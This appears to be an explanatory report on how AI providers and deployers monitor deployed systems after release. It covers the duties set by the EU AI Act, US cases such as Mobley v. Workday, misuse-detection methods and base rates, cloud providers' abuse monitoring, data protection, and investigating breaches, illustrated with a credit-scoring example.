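Six months is a short time to keep logs of lending decisions. A borrower who received a loan in January may not miss a payment until the following year. By then the lender could lawfully have deleted the record of how the tool scored him, and nobody could check whether the score was right. A lender subject to EU financial-services law keeps the logs with its other regulatory records and may have to keep them longer. The contract should set a period that matches the life of the loan, within the limits of data-protection law.

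A deployer that has reason to think a system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and, without undue delay, tell both the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Unlawful discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights, so a lender that finds good evidence of it must notify the authority as well as the software company, and cannot keep using the system to score applicants while it waits for a reply.

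### Data the provider may never receive

Article 72 requires the provider to analyse data that "may be provided by deployers" or may come from other sources. No article plainly requires a deployer to send performance data at regular intervals. The lender must inform the provider "where relevant", but it could argue that repayment records are commercially sensitive and not relevant. The software company would then have a legal duty to study its tool's performance but lack the repayment records it needs to do so.

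The software company could partly close this gap through the instructions for use. The lender must follow them and base its monitoring on them, so an instruction to report refusals and defaults every quarter might turn a request into something close to a legal duty. How far this would work is uncertain, since an authority might regard such a report as a commercial matter rather than part of using the system. A separate contractual promise is safer, and the software company has the most power to obtain one before the sale.

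The gap in what providers learn from deployers is widest in finance. A lender that complies with EU rules on the internal governance of financial institutions is treated as meeting its monitoring duty under the Act. This spares it from running two monitoring programmes for the same tool, but the governance rules are meant to keep the bank sound, and a bank can satisfy its supervisor without telling a software supplier anything. The exemption covers only monitoring, so the duty to warn of risks and serious incidents probably still applies.

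Police forces have a broader exception. Neither the provider's duty to monitor nor the deployer's duty to inform covers law-enforcement authorities' "sensitive operational data", which the Act defines as data about preventing or investigating crime whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. This is reasonable because a private supplier, perhaps a foreign one, has no obvious right to know whom detectives are watching. But a company that supplies a tool for predicting crime may need some of this data. It has to know what officers found when they acted on a prediction to tell whether the prediction was good or merely sent more officers to the same street.

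The exception does not cover all police data. A force could often give its supplier summary figures, such as the share of alerts that proved wrong, without endangering a case. The Act also makes public authorities responsible for some of the checking of one technology, the identification of people in recorded footage. The force must document each use, show the file to the authorities on request and report to them every year, though again without disclosing sensitive operational data. This helps the authorities oversee the force, but the supplier may learn nothing from it about how to improve the system.

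### Reporting serious incidents

A *serious incident* is a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A credit-scoring tool is most likely to cause the last of these, through discrimination.

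A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider must make a formal report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* also sets outer limits, which run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident:

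- 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of the law that harms people in several member states
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

A company can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The software company therefore cannot correct the scoring code overnight without telling them first, and investigate the old version afterwards. If the lender cannot reach the software company, the reporting rules apply to the lender instead.

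These deadlines suit accidents better than patterns of unfair scoring. The date of an injury is clear, but unfair scoring may first appear as a small difference between groups, which grows over several months and might have an innocent explanation. The Act does not specify when such a difference becomes an incident of which the company is "aware". A company that never compares groups might never become aware, although failing to compare them could itself breach the monitoring duty. The software company and the lender can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance how large a difference will trigger a joint legal assessment, and by recording when each of them saw the figures.

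The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reports by August 2025. In its *AI Act* (2025) notice, the Commission announced a draft on 26 September 2025 and asked for examples of how the reporting duty overlaps with other reporting rules. If providers of Annex III systems already report incidents under equivalent EU laws, the Act requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights, so they would still have to report a discrimination case under the Act.

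Reports normally go to an authority in the country where the incident happened. Under the Omnibus, they go to the AI Office instead when one company or corporate group made both the model and the system, with exceptions for regulated products, some financial institutions' systems and several other cases. The software company bought its model from an unrelated laboratory, so it would report to the national authority.

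### How a company becomes a provider

The provider of an AI system is the person or company that develops it, or has it developed, and sells it under their own name. The software company is the provider because it turned a general model into a credit-scoring product, even though the laboratory did most of the technical work.

A deployer can become a provider, sometimes without noticing. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, if it substantially modifies such a system and the system remains high-risk, or if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the lender had told its loan officers to paste applications into a general office chatbot and ask who was likely to repay, instead of buying the scoring tool. The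 lender would have given the chatbot a high-risk purpose and taken on the provider's duties, including a monitoring plan and technical documentation.

Only the rule on names applies "without prejudice" to contracts that allocate the obligations differently, so a lender that sells the tool's scores under its own brand can arrange for the software company to keep doing the provider's work. The rules for companies that modify a system or change its purpose contain no such wording.

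When a new provider takes over in one of these ways, the first company is no longer the provider of that particular system but must still help the new one. Under the Omnibus, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The first company is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Acceptable-use terms can therefore affect a supplier's legal duties as well as its customers' conduct. A chatbot company that bans credit scoring outright does not have to give documentation to a lender that ignores the ban. A company that permits credit scoring on conditions, as Anthropic does, would find it much harder to claim this exemption.

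Under a separate rule, the software company and the laboratory must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the laboratory will give so that the software company can meet its own obligations. The Omnibus added AI models to this rule by name. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish the weights. The Omnibus also introduced fines for failing to help a new provider or to sign a written agreement. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

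This strengthens a small customer's position against a laboratory that offers only a standard contract, because the laboratory now has something to lose if the contract gives too little help. But the Act leaves the parties to decide how much help is enough, and the AI Office's model terms, if it writes any, will be voluntary. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) adds that real value chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act, and change faster. If a cloud company hosts the model, for example, the software company may need help from both the host and the laboratory, and an agreement with one will not bind the other.

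### What model providers must watch

The laboratory has had its own duties as the provider of a *general-purpose AI model* since August 2025. It must give companies that build on the model its acceptable-use policy and enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. Providers of models with *systemic risk* must also assess and reduce the largest risks, and track and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs to this class.

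The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to show some other way of complying. The chapter on safety and security asks providers of systemic-risk models to keep gathering information after release about what the model can do, how it tends to behave, what tools and access it has, and what effects it produces. If a provider also runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model inside them.

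The code suggests methods and leaves the choice to the provider. The methods include collecting user feedback, setting up channels for anonymous reports, rewarding people who find faults, and watching public forums and software repositories to see how people use the model. A provider can also analyse logs in ways that protect privacy, and collect information about breaches of its use restrictions and the incidents that follow. These last two methods come close to the misuse monitoring that Javadi and colleagues proposed in 2020.

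The code concentrates on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. A laboratory could follow it carefully without ever checking whether a customer's tool treats borrowers fairly. That focus makes sense because a laboratory sees little of lending outcomes, but the software company therefore cannot treat the laboratory's compliance as evidence that its own product is fair.

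Model providers' deadlines for reporting incidents resemble those for high-risk systems. Providers have 2 days to report a critical-infrastructure disruption, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of the model's weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which also notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

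### The United States

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, so duties after release come from state statutes and older laws against discrimination. Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2024, came closest to the European approach. It covered lending, hiring and other important decisions, and required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Deployers had to assess the system's effects every year and let people appeal an unfavourable decision, with human review where feasible. A developer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general and its known customers. The laboratory and software company in the example might find this last duty easier to apply than Europe's incident rules, because it explicitly covers discrimination.

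Colorado's governor signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes. The 2024 text shows what a state can require, but it may no longer match what Colorado requires, so a company that lends there should check the current statute.

*Mobley v. Workday* tests how far older law applies to a supplier. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminated against him when employers used them. Although Workday was not the employer, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue in July 2024 on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to its software.

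Two rulings in the summer of 2026 also went largely against Workday. In June the judge let claims under California's discrimination law proceed, even for applicants outside California. MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026) quotes her as finding that the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged that Workday took part in the misconduct from its California headquarters. The trade publication HR Dive reports that Workday had not disputed that it designed, maintained and controlled the tools there. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allows applicants to bring *disparate impact* claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Such claims concern practices that harm one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it.

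These rulings allowed the claims to go forward but did not find that the tools discriminated. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop the applicants from suing as a group, and Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday argues that it is a software vendor that made none of the decisions, and that each employer chose which features to switch on and whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. The court will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

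Workday's argument has some force, since a supplier should not answer for an employer that ignored its tool and rejected people for its own reasons. But the employer usually cannot see why the software ranked one applicant below another, and a fault in the software can recur at hundreds of employers. If only employers were liable, the supplier would have the least reason to look for such faults, even though it is best able to correct them. It seems sensible to divide responsibility according to control, so that a supplier that trains, runs and updates a scoring system answers for faults in the scores, and the employer answers for how it used them.

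The case also shows how hard it is to obtain evidence. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the company had disclosed contained no ages. Workday has tested its tools for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that it need not hand over the testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that legal privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated them and used the results. Privilege may encourage companies to test, since they need not fear that every bad result will reach court. It also means that a customer who wants to see a supplier's bias tests should secure that right in the contract and ask for tests run as ordinary product monitoring.

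### Legal roles in the lending example

If the software company and the lender are both in the EU, and the tool first goes on sale after 2 December 2027, their roles are fairly clear. If the tool is already on sale by then, they would be wise to write the same duties into their contract, because a significant redesign could make those duties binding later.

| Party | Legal role | Main duties after release | What would change the role |
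|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Provider of a general-purpose model | Inform the software company about the model; agree in writing on further help; track and report serious incidents if the model has systemic risk | Selling a credit-scoring tool of its own |
| Software company | Provider of a high-risk system | Run the monitoring system and plan; report and investigate serious incidents; correct the tool | The lender substantially modifying the tool, which makes the lender the provider of that version |
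| Lender | Deployer | Follow the instructions; assign competent reviewers; monitor; keep logs; warn the provider and authorities; inform applicants | Putting its own name on the tool, substantially modifying it, or giving a general chatbot the same job |
| Loan officer | No separate role | Carry out the oversight that the lender assigns, with the training and authority the lender must provide | None while acting for the lender |
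| Loan applicant | Affected person | None, but can ask the lender to explain the tool's part in a significant adverse decision | None |

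## Collecting usage data and detecting misuse

Even with a contractual right to monitor its customers, a provider has to find the few requests worth investigating among a very large number. Javadi and colleagues outlined a procedure in 2020. One program gathers records of customers' requests, and another checks them against *misuse indicators*, measurable patterns of use that justify a closer look but do not prove a breach. A match produces an alert, and a person decides whether to investigate.

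In the lending example, the laboratory would run this procedure on the software company's account, and the software company would run its own version on the lenders that use its tool.

### What a provider can record

*Usage metadata* are records about a request that leave out its content, such as the time, the account, the internet address, the size of the input and the computing power used. Providers already hold most of these for billing. Suppose the software company normally sends the laboratory 4,000 requests a day, all in office hours. The metadata would show a jump to 40,000 overnight, but not the reason for it. Metadata intrude least on privacy, but an internet address can identify a person, and the hourly volume could tell competitors how much business a lender does.

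*Content data* are the requests and responses. They reveal far more than other usage data about what the tool is being used for. The laboratory would have to inspect content to discover, for instance, that somebody had started to put applicants' social media posts into the tool. Content data also pose the greatest privacy risk. A loan application may mention an illness that explains a missed payment, and the applicant has probably never heard of the laboratory.

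Processing a request also creates by-products. To compare two faces, for example, software first turns each into an encoding, a list of numbers that describes the face. A provider could keep the encodings, delete the photographs, and still count how many different people a customer looks for. This protects privacy only partly, because encodings can still be used to identify people. With language models, a similar by-product is the score a safety classifier gives a prompt. OpenAI describes such scores as metadata derived from customer content and may log them alongside the prompts. A lender that wants no trace of its loan applications in a provider's logs should therefore ask about the scores as well as the text.

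The last type is *derived data*, such as a profile of how many requests a customer usually sends and which services it combines. Javadi and colleagues think that general figures of this kind are unlikely to count as personal data. The figures are also useful because a provider can keep them after deleting the underlying records. For example, a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days can still see a change that took a year if it has kept the daily totals.

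Providers can reasonably start with metadata and profiles, and inspect content only when these leave a real question unanswered. None of these records would show whether the tool treats applicants fairly.

### Looking for known risks

A provider that knows how customers might misuse a service can look for signs of that misuse. Javadi and colleagues identified such signs for face recognition, where the main concern was surveillance of whole populations. Possible signs of such surveillance include a high rate of face searches, many faces in one image, and a large number of different faces over time. Repeated searches for one face across unrelated images suggest that the customer is tracking a person. Some signs appear only when the provider looks at two services together. For example, a customer that searches the same pictures for faces and for placards may be screening a protest.

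Some providers had already set technical limits that could have a similar effect. Microsoft restricted the rate of requests to its face service, and Amazon's detected no more than 100 faces in an image, although Javadi and colleagues could not tell whether Amazon set this limit with surveillance in mind.

Counting different faces is harder than counting requests, because the provider has to recognise when two pictures show the same person. *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, a 2021 follow-up by Javadi, Norval and colleagues, tried clustering, which groups similar items, and found it promising. Encodings of one person's face lie close together, so the number of groups gives an estimate of the number of people. The check also has to be fast if it is to keep up with a busy service. *Usage Pattern Monitoring for the misuse of 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, 2020) timed several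 ways of comparing faces as the list grew.

The same approach works for a lending tool if someone first translates the acceptable-use terms into indicators a computer can measure. The examples below can each have an innocent explanation.

| Rule | Possible indicator | Who could see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A qualified person reviews each score | Officers confirm most scores within seconds and almost never change one | Software company | Officers study the file before they open the score |
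| No decision without a person | Thousands of requests arrive at night, when no officer is at work | Laboratory and software company | The lender is rescoring its existing loans |
| No scoring of social behaviour | Requests include text from social media | Either company, if it inspects content | An applicant who sells goods online sent the page as proof of income |
| Use for lending only | Requests contain CVs | Either company, if it inspects content | An applicant sent a CV as proof of employment |

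The software company is much better placed than the laboratory to check the human-review rule. It can log when an officer opens a file and enters a decision, and it can do so without reading anything about the applicant.

### Looking for unusual behaviour

Nobody can list every misuse in advance, so Javadi and colleagues also proposed looking for behaviour that is merely unusual. Security teams do the same when they monitor a computer network for odd traffic that might indicate an intruder.

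A provider can compare a customer's current usage with its past usage. A firm that suddenly makes far more face searches, or combines them with another service for the first time, may be worth reviewing. This comparison doesn't work for new customers, and it will miss a customer that has broken the rules steadily from its first day.

A provider can also compare customers. The 2021 follow-up used clustering for this too, grouping customers by their patterns of use and picking out those that fitted no common pattern. This assumes most customers behave properly, which may be wrong. If officers at most lenders approve scores after a two-second glance, the lender whose officers take ten minutes will be the outlier. Comparing customers is therefore a poor way to find a bad practice that a whole industry shares, and a fixed indicator such as a minimum review time would work better.

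All the lenders' requests reach the laboratory through the software company's account, so the laboratory might not notice if a small lender tripled its requests, because the total would change little. The software company could solve this by labeling each request with a code that distinguishes the lender without naming it.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well any of these methods work. In 2020, Javadi listed the lack of real-world data among the main challenges, and cloud companies have little reason to hand over their customers' records. The 2021 follow-up offers a checklist for judging an indicator by how accurate it is, whether its data represent real use, what it costs to run, how sensitive the records are and how long the provider keeps them. It also includes circumvention, since customers who know what a provider looks for can change their behaviour to avoid detection.

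### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which misuse the service, and its detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 95 misusing accounts and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is correct. For at least half the alerts to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 honest accounts.

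A second check can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones. About 86 true alerts and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are now correct. If an investigator needs half an hour for each alert, the work falls from about 5,000 hours to 93, but the provider now misses 14 or 15 of the 100 misusers instead of five.

This calculation assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's. If both checks react to the same alarming words, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors. If it keeps half of the false alerts instead of 1%, about 5,000 honest customers will still be on the list. A better second check uses different evidence, such as the customer's history or stated business.

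In this example, a provider with a contractual right to suspend customers on suspicion alone would shut out 9,999 honest customers to stop 95 misusers if it suspended everyone its detector flagged.

False alerts are a much smaller problem when a breach is common. If the software company had 100 lenders and 20 of them rushed their reviews, a detector with the same accuracy would flag 19 of the 20 and, on average, fewer than one of the careful lenders. A system provider checking its own customers for a common breach can therefore trust its alerts far more than a laboratory searching a million accounts for a rare one.

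### How the large cloud companies describe their monitoring

The large cloud companies describe publicly how they detect misuse, and most describe both an automatic check and a further review. Microsoft gives one of the fullest accounts, for the OpenAI models it hosts. Classifiers sort prompts and outputs by type of harm and severity. A second program then scores the customer's pattern of use. The score rises if harmful content is frequent or severe, and if the customer seems to be acting on purpose, for example by repeatedly trying to get around the model's restrictions.

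Microsoft may then sample the suspicious prompts and outputs for review. By default another AI model reviews them, and an employee steps in when the model is unavailable or not confident enough. The employee needs a manager's approval for access and, for services that run in the European Economic Area, must be located there. If the review confirms the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain. This process resembles the two checks in the calculation above, but the AI reviewer reads the same text as the classifier, so their errors are probably not independent.

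According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, last updated in September 2025, Google may log a customer's prompts if a classifier detects suspicious activity that needs investigating. Authorised employees may then read the prompts and ask the customer for clarification. This logging applies only to customers who are on Google's standard terms and do not pay by invoice. Invoiced customers tend to be larger businesses, so the logging may not cover the firms whose misuse could affect the most people.

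| Company | What it may keep | Who reviews it | How customers can limit this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, October 2025 | Prompts and outputs for human review | An AI model, then staff if needed | Approved customers can switch off storage and human review |
| Google Cloud, September 2025 | Prompts, for up to 30 days after a classifier's warning | Staff | Customers can apply to opt out |
| AWS, August 2026 | Flagged traffic or all traffic, depending on the model, for up to 30 days | Software, and AWS staff where a developer requires it | Eligible customers can ask for zero retention on OpenAI models |
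| OpenAI, November 2026 | Prompts and responses, normally for up to 30 days | Software, and staff in some cases | Approved customers can keep their content out of the logs |

These systems mainly look for harmful content. AWS, for instance, gives text that incites violence as an example of what its classifiers detect. Its April 2026 documentation said it might share anonymised figures from the classifiers with the companies whose models it hosts. But a lender that refuses applicants without human review sends ordinary text, which a classifier for violent or sexual content won't flag. The published processes would probably miss most breaches of the conditions for high-risk uses, so a provider that wants to detect those breaches needs other indicators.

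### Customers whose content the provider does not keep

Exemptions from storage exist because some customers, which might include lenders, handle information that they do not want to share with a cloud company or have no right to share. Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without human review. It may still run automatic checks on an exempt customer's prompts as it processes them. If it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, it may ask the customer to accept human review or risk losing access.

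OpenAI makes customers with an exemption responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies. If the software company obtained an exemption, it would take over much of the laboratory's monitoring, so it should have working indicators of its own before it applies. OpenAI can withdraw the exemption for particular models after written notice if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. People may then review the content that OpenAI's classifiers flag.

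A provider that stores nothing can still check each request as it arrives. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some misuse becomes visible only across several requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of questions that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

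Laboratories have responded to this in different ways. Anthropic introduced the 30-day storage rule mentioned earlier. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing, in which software examines related requests and sends the company a narrow warning signal without the text behind it. The data can stay on the customer's own machines. By November, OpenAI's documentation listed this as an option for customers who set up storage they control.

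OpenAI's approach protects customers better against curious employees and stolen logs. Software still reads the prompts, because it cannot find patterns in text it cannot process, and the customer has to trust that it sends only what the provider has promised. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes technical guarantees for this, including encryption and remote attestation, a way to prove which program a distant computer is running. Tetali lists appeals among the unsolved challenges. If the software flags a lender by mistake and nobody at the provider can see the text, the lender may have to clear itself by handing over the loan applications it wanted to protect.

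### Finding patterns without reading conversations

A provider may also want to know how common a kind of misuse is, which it can learn without identifying anyone. Anthropic does this with Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), which its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes. Claude first answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation in a sample, as it did in the study of November 2025 transcripts. Software tallies the multiple-choice answers and groups the open-ended ones by similarity, and Claude writes a short description of each group. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Staff who use it for research see the totals and descriptions but never the conversations.

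Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the results of three such studies. In two weeks, they could not identify any user. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the group's description repeated distinctive wording from the software, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. This is good evidence that the published results protected individuals, but the test did not cover Anthropic's handling of user data in general.

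The tool can overstate harm. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. Its instructions also encourage it to describe harmful behaviour clearly, which can make a group of conversations sound worse than it is. Anthropic advises researchers to allow answers such as "nothing notable", or to have a separate classifier select the worrying conversations first.

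In October 2026, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* applied the tool to 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. About 0.002%, or one in 50,000, broke Anthropic's election rules.

Such a low figure supports the base-rate example's assumption that misuse of a particular kind can be very rare, but it is a rough estimate. If the percentage refers to the whole sample, it rests on about five conversations, and the true rate could be less than half or more than twice as high by chance alone. The figure also leaves out any violations Claude failed to recognise. The week was also quiet compared with what followed. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back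 on the 2026 midterms* (2026), which still describes misuse as rare.

The study covered people who chat with Claude on Anthropic's own app, so its result cannot be applied to businesses that build products on the model. The research studies that the Imperial College team tested left out business and API customers. The method could include these customers, but its minimum group size limits what it could find. If one lender among thousands of customers broke the rules in an unusual way, the tool would drop the group that contained it. A provider can use this kind of analysis to decide which indicators to build, but then needs account-level records to identify the customer responsible.

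### Data protection law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person, including an automatic scan that stores nothing. A provider that monitors for its own purposes is probably a *controller*, the party that decides why and how to process the data and carries most of the legal duties. This holds even if the provider only follows the customer's instructions when it runs the model.

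The GDPR is strictest about *special categories* of data, such as health, religion and ethnic origin. Javadi and colleagues argue that a provider usually could not process such data for monitoring without people's explicit consent. But the provider cannot tell which requests contain it, or whom to ask, until it has processed the requests. In the lending example, the laboratory would need consent from an applicant who mentioned an illness, but it has no contact with applicants and would discover the illness only by scanning the application.

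Providers can do a good deal of monitoring without facing this dilemma, because metadata and customer totals rarely reveal anyone's health or religion. For ordinary personal data, the GDPR also accepts grounds other than consent, including a company's legitimate interests where these outweigh the effect on the person. The dilemma is hardest to avoid when providers routinely scan content, as the cloud companies do with their classifiers.

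Anonymous results fall outside the GDPR, and Anthropic judges its published groups by three tests from the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines. Nobody should be able to single out a person in the data, link the data to other information about that person, or infer anything specific about them. Passing these tests makes the results safer to publish, but it does not settle whether the company could lawfully analyse the original conversations.

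Javadi and colleagues suggested that a law requiring providers to monitor could solve the problem, because the GDPR allows special-category data to be used for a substantial public interest if a law provides suitable safeguards. The AI Act's monitoring duty for high-risk systems falls on the software company and mainly concerns how well the tool performs, so a laboratory probably could not rely on it to scan every customer's prompts for misuse.

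### Liability, and the reward for looking away

The other legal worry in 2020 was that a provider could lose its protection from liability for customers' illegal content if it monitored them. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has since addressed part of this worry. Under Article 7, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 7 DSA*, companies that carry or store other people's content do not lose the protection "solely because" they investigate illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and with care.

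Companies still have some incentive not to look for illegal content, because they must act quickly on any they find. Article 7 also helps only companies that qualify for the protection, and AI providers may not. It concerns illegal content, whereas many breaches of acceptable-use terms are legal.

American law gives companies a similar reason not to look for misuse. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that federal privacy law generally lets companies monitor their own services, for instance with users' consent or to protect their property. Online services must report child sexual abuse material that they find, but need not search for it. Courts have accepted the reporting duty partly because it does not require a search, which could count as a government search under the Constitution if the law forced private companies to conduct it. A company can therefore avoid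 making reports by not looking, or by designing a service that it cannot inspect.

De Mello Barreto considers record-keeping as an alternative. Since 1970, American banks have had to keep records of customers and transactions and report large transactions. The Supreme Court upheld these requirements in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. Conversations with an AI can be far more intimate than bank records, so courts might demand stronger safeguards, such as scanning only for defined dangers and deleting the data after a set period.

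De Mello Barreto is concerned with catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, where the evidence is in the conversation itself. A record-keeping duty would be easier to justify for a lending tool. The useful records would be the number of scores, the version of the tool, the time each loan officer spent and whether the officer changed the result. A law requiring the software company to keep these records would remove much of the advantage of not monitoring how the tool is used, and the company could comply without anyone reading an application.

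## Investigating a suspected breach and choosing a response

Suppose the software company's records show that officers at one lender confirm nearly every score within two seconds. The company has to find out what happened and choose a response without losing the evidence or punishing the wrong people.

### From an alert to a decision

Investigators should save the records first, because many are deleted after a set period. A cloud company that deletes prompts after 30 days may have nothing left by the time a customer answers a letter. The software company should copy the times when officers opened files and entered decisions, along with the tool's version and settings. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends also keeping organisational records, such as changes made after release, documented safeguards and who approved what. These might show that the software company caused the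 problem itself, for example by moving the "confirm" button in an update. Investigators should copy only the records the alert concerns, because applicants' files are still private during an investigation.

The next step is to ask the customer, in neutral terms, how a loan officer handles an application. This works better than an accusation because the officers may be reading the file before they open the score. If the provider suspects only that reviews are rushed, it can wait a week for the lender's reply. But asking also warns a customer who is knowingly breaking the terms, so the provider should act first when the possible harm is serious and could happen quickly. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this approach to violence. Trained staff read a flagged conversation in context, and if they find an offence that merits a ban, the company aims to revoke access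 immediately.

Investigators also need to know who broke the rule. If one officer in 30 confirms scores in two seconds and the others take ten minutes, the lender can retrain that officer. If all 30 do it, the problem is the lender's own practice, probably a target that leaves no time for review.

Sometimes the account holder is a victim. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes criminals who stole API keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider has to cancel such a key, but it should not treat the owner as the offender. In other cases the deployer is at fault and the end users are innocent. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic alleges that the Chinese AI firms Moonshot and DeepSeek routed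 live conversations with their own customers through Claude and trained their models on its answers. An investigator who read those customers' messages one at a time would probably have seen nothing wrong.

The response should fit the breach:

| Response | When it fits | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A first or minor breach by a cooperative customer | The lender has two weeks to show that officers read the files |
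| Limit | A breach confined to one feature or a few users | The tool removes one-click confirmation or blocks one officer's login |
| Suspension | Serious harm that continues, or a customer that will not answer | The lender loses the tool until proper reviews resume, while other lenders keep it |
| Termination | A deliberate or repeated breach | The contract ends, but the lender keeps the records of past decisions |
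| Report to authorities, alone or with another response | The law requires it, or someone is in danger | The regulator receives evidence that the tool discriminated |

OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists factors the company considers, including legal requirements, the severity of the violation, and past or repeat violations. A provider that sells to businesses should also consider how many innocent people would lose the service.

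A customer can appeal effectively only if it knows what the provider thinks it did. OpenAI says that it "may" notify users of its reasons and "may" reassess a decision, which leaves it much discretion. The software company could go further and promise written reasons, a reviewer who did not make the original decision, and a deadline, because applicants are waiting. The lender could then answer with a sample of files that contain its officers' notes.

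Finally, the provider should check whether the activity has moved. OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and tries to detect new ones. The software company could look for a new account in the name of the lender's subsidiary, or for another customer whose requests rose as the suspended lender's stopped. The company cannot see whether the lender has gone to a competitor.

### Microsoft and the Israeli Ministry of Defense

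One of the best-documented investigations of a large customer concerns the Israeli Ministry of Defense. Microsoft sells the ministry software, Azure cloud storage and AI services such as translation. The company's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The AP later wrote in SecurityWeek (*Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*) that the military used Azure to compile intelligence from mass surveillance, including phone calls and text messages that it transcribed and translated.

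In May, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

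On 6 August the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the journalists could not tell how much belonged to the unit. Intelligence sources said the army had used the recordings to plan air strikes and find grounds for arrests. Several also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft replied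 that it had not known of any such surveillance, and the Israeli military denied working with Microsoft to store or process data.

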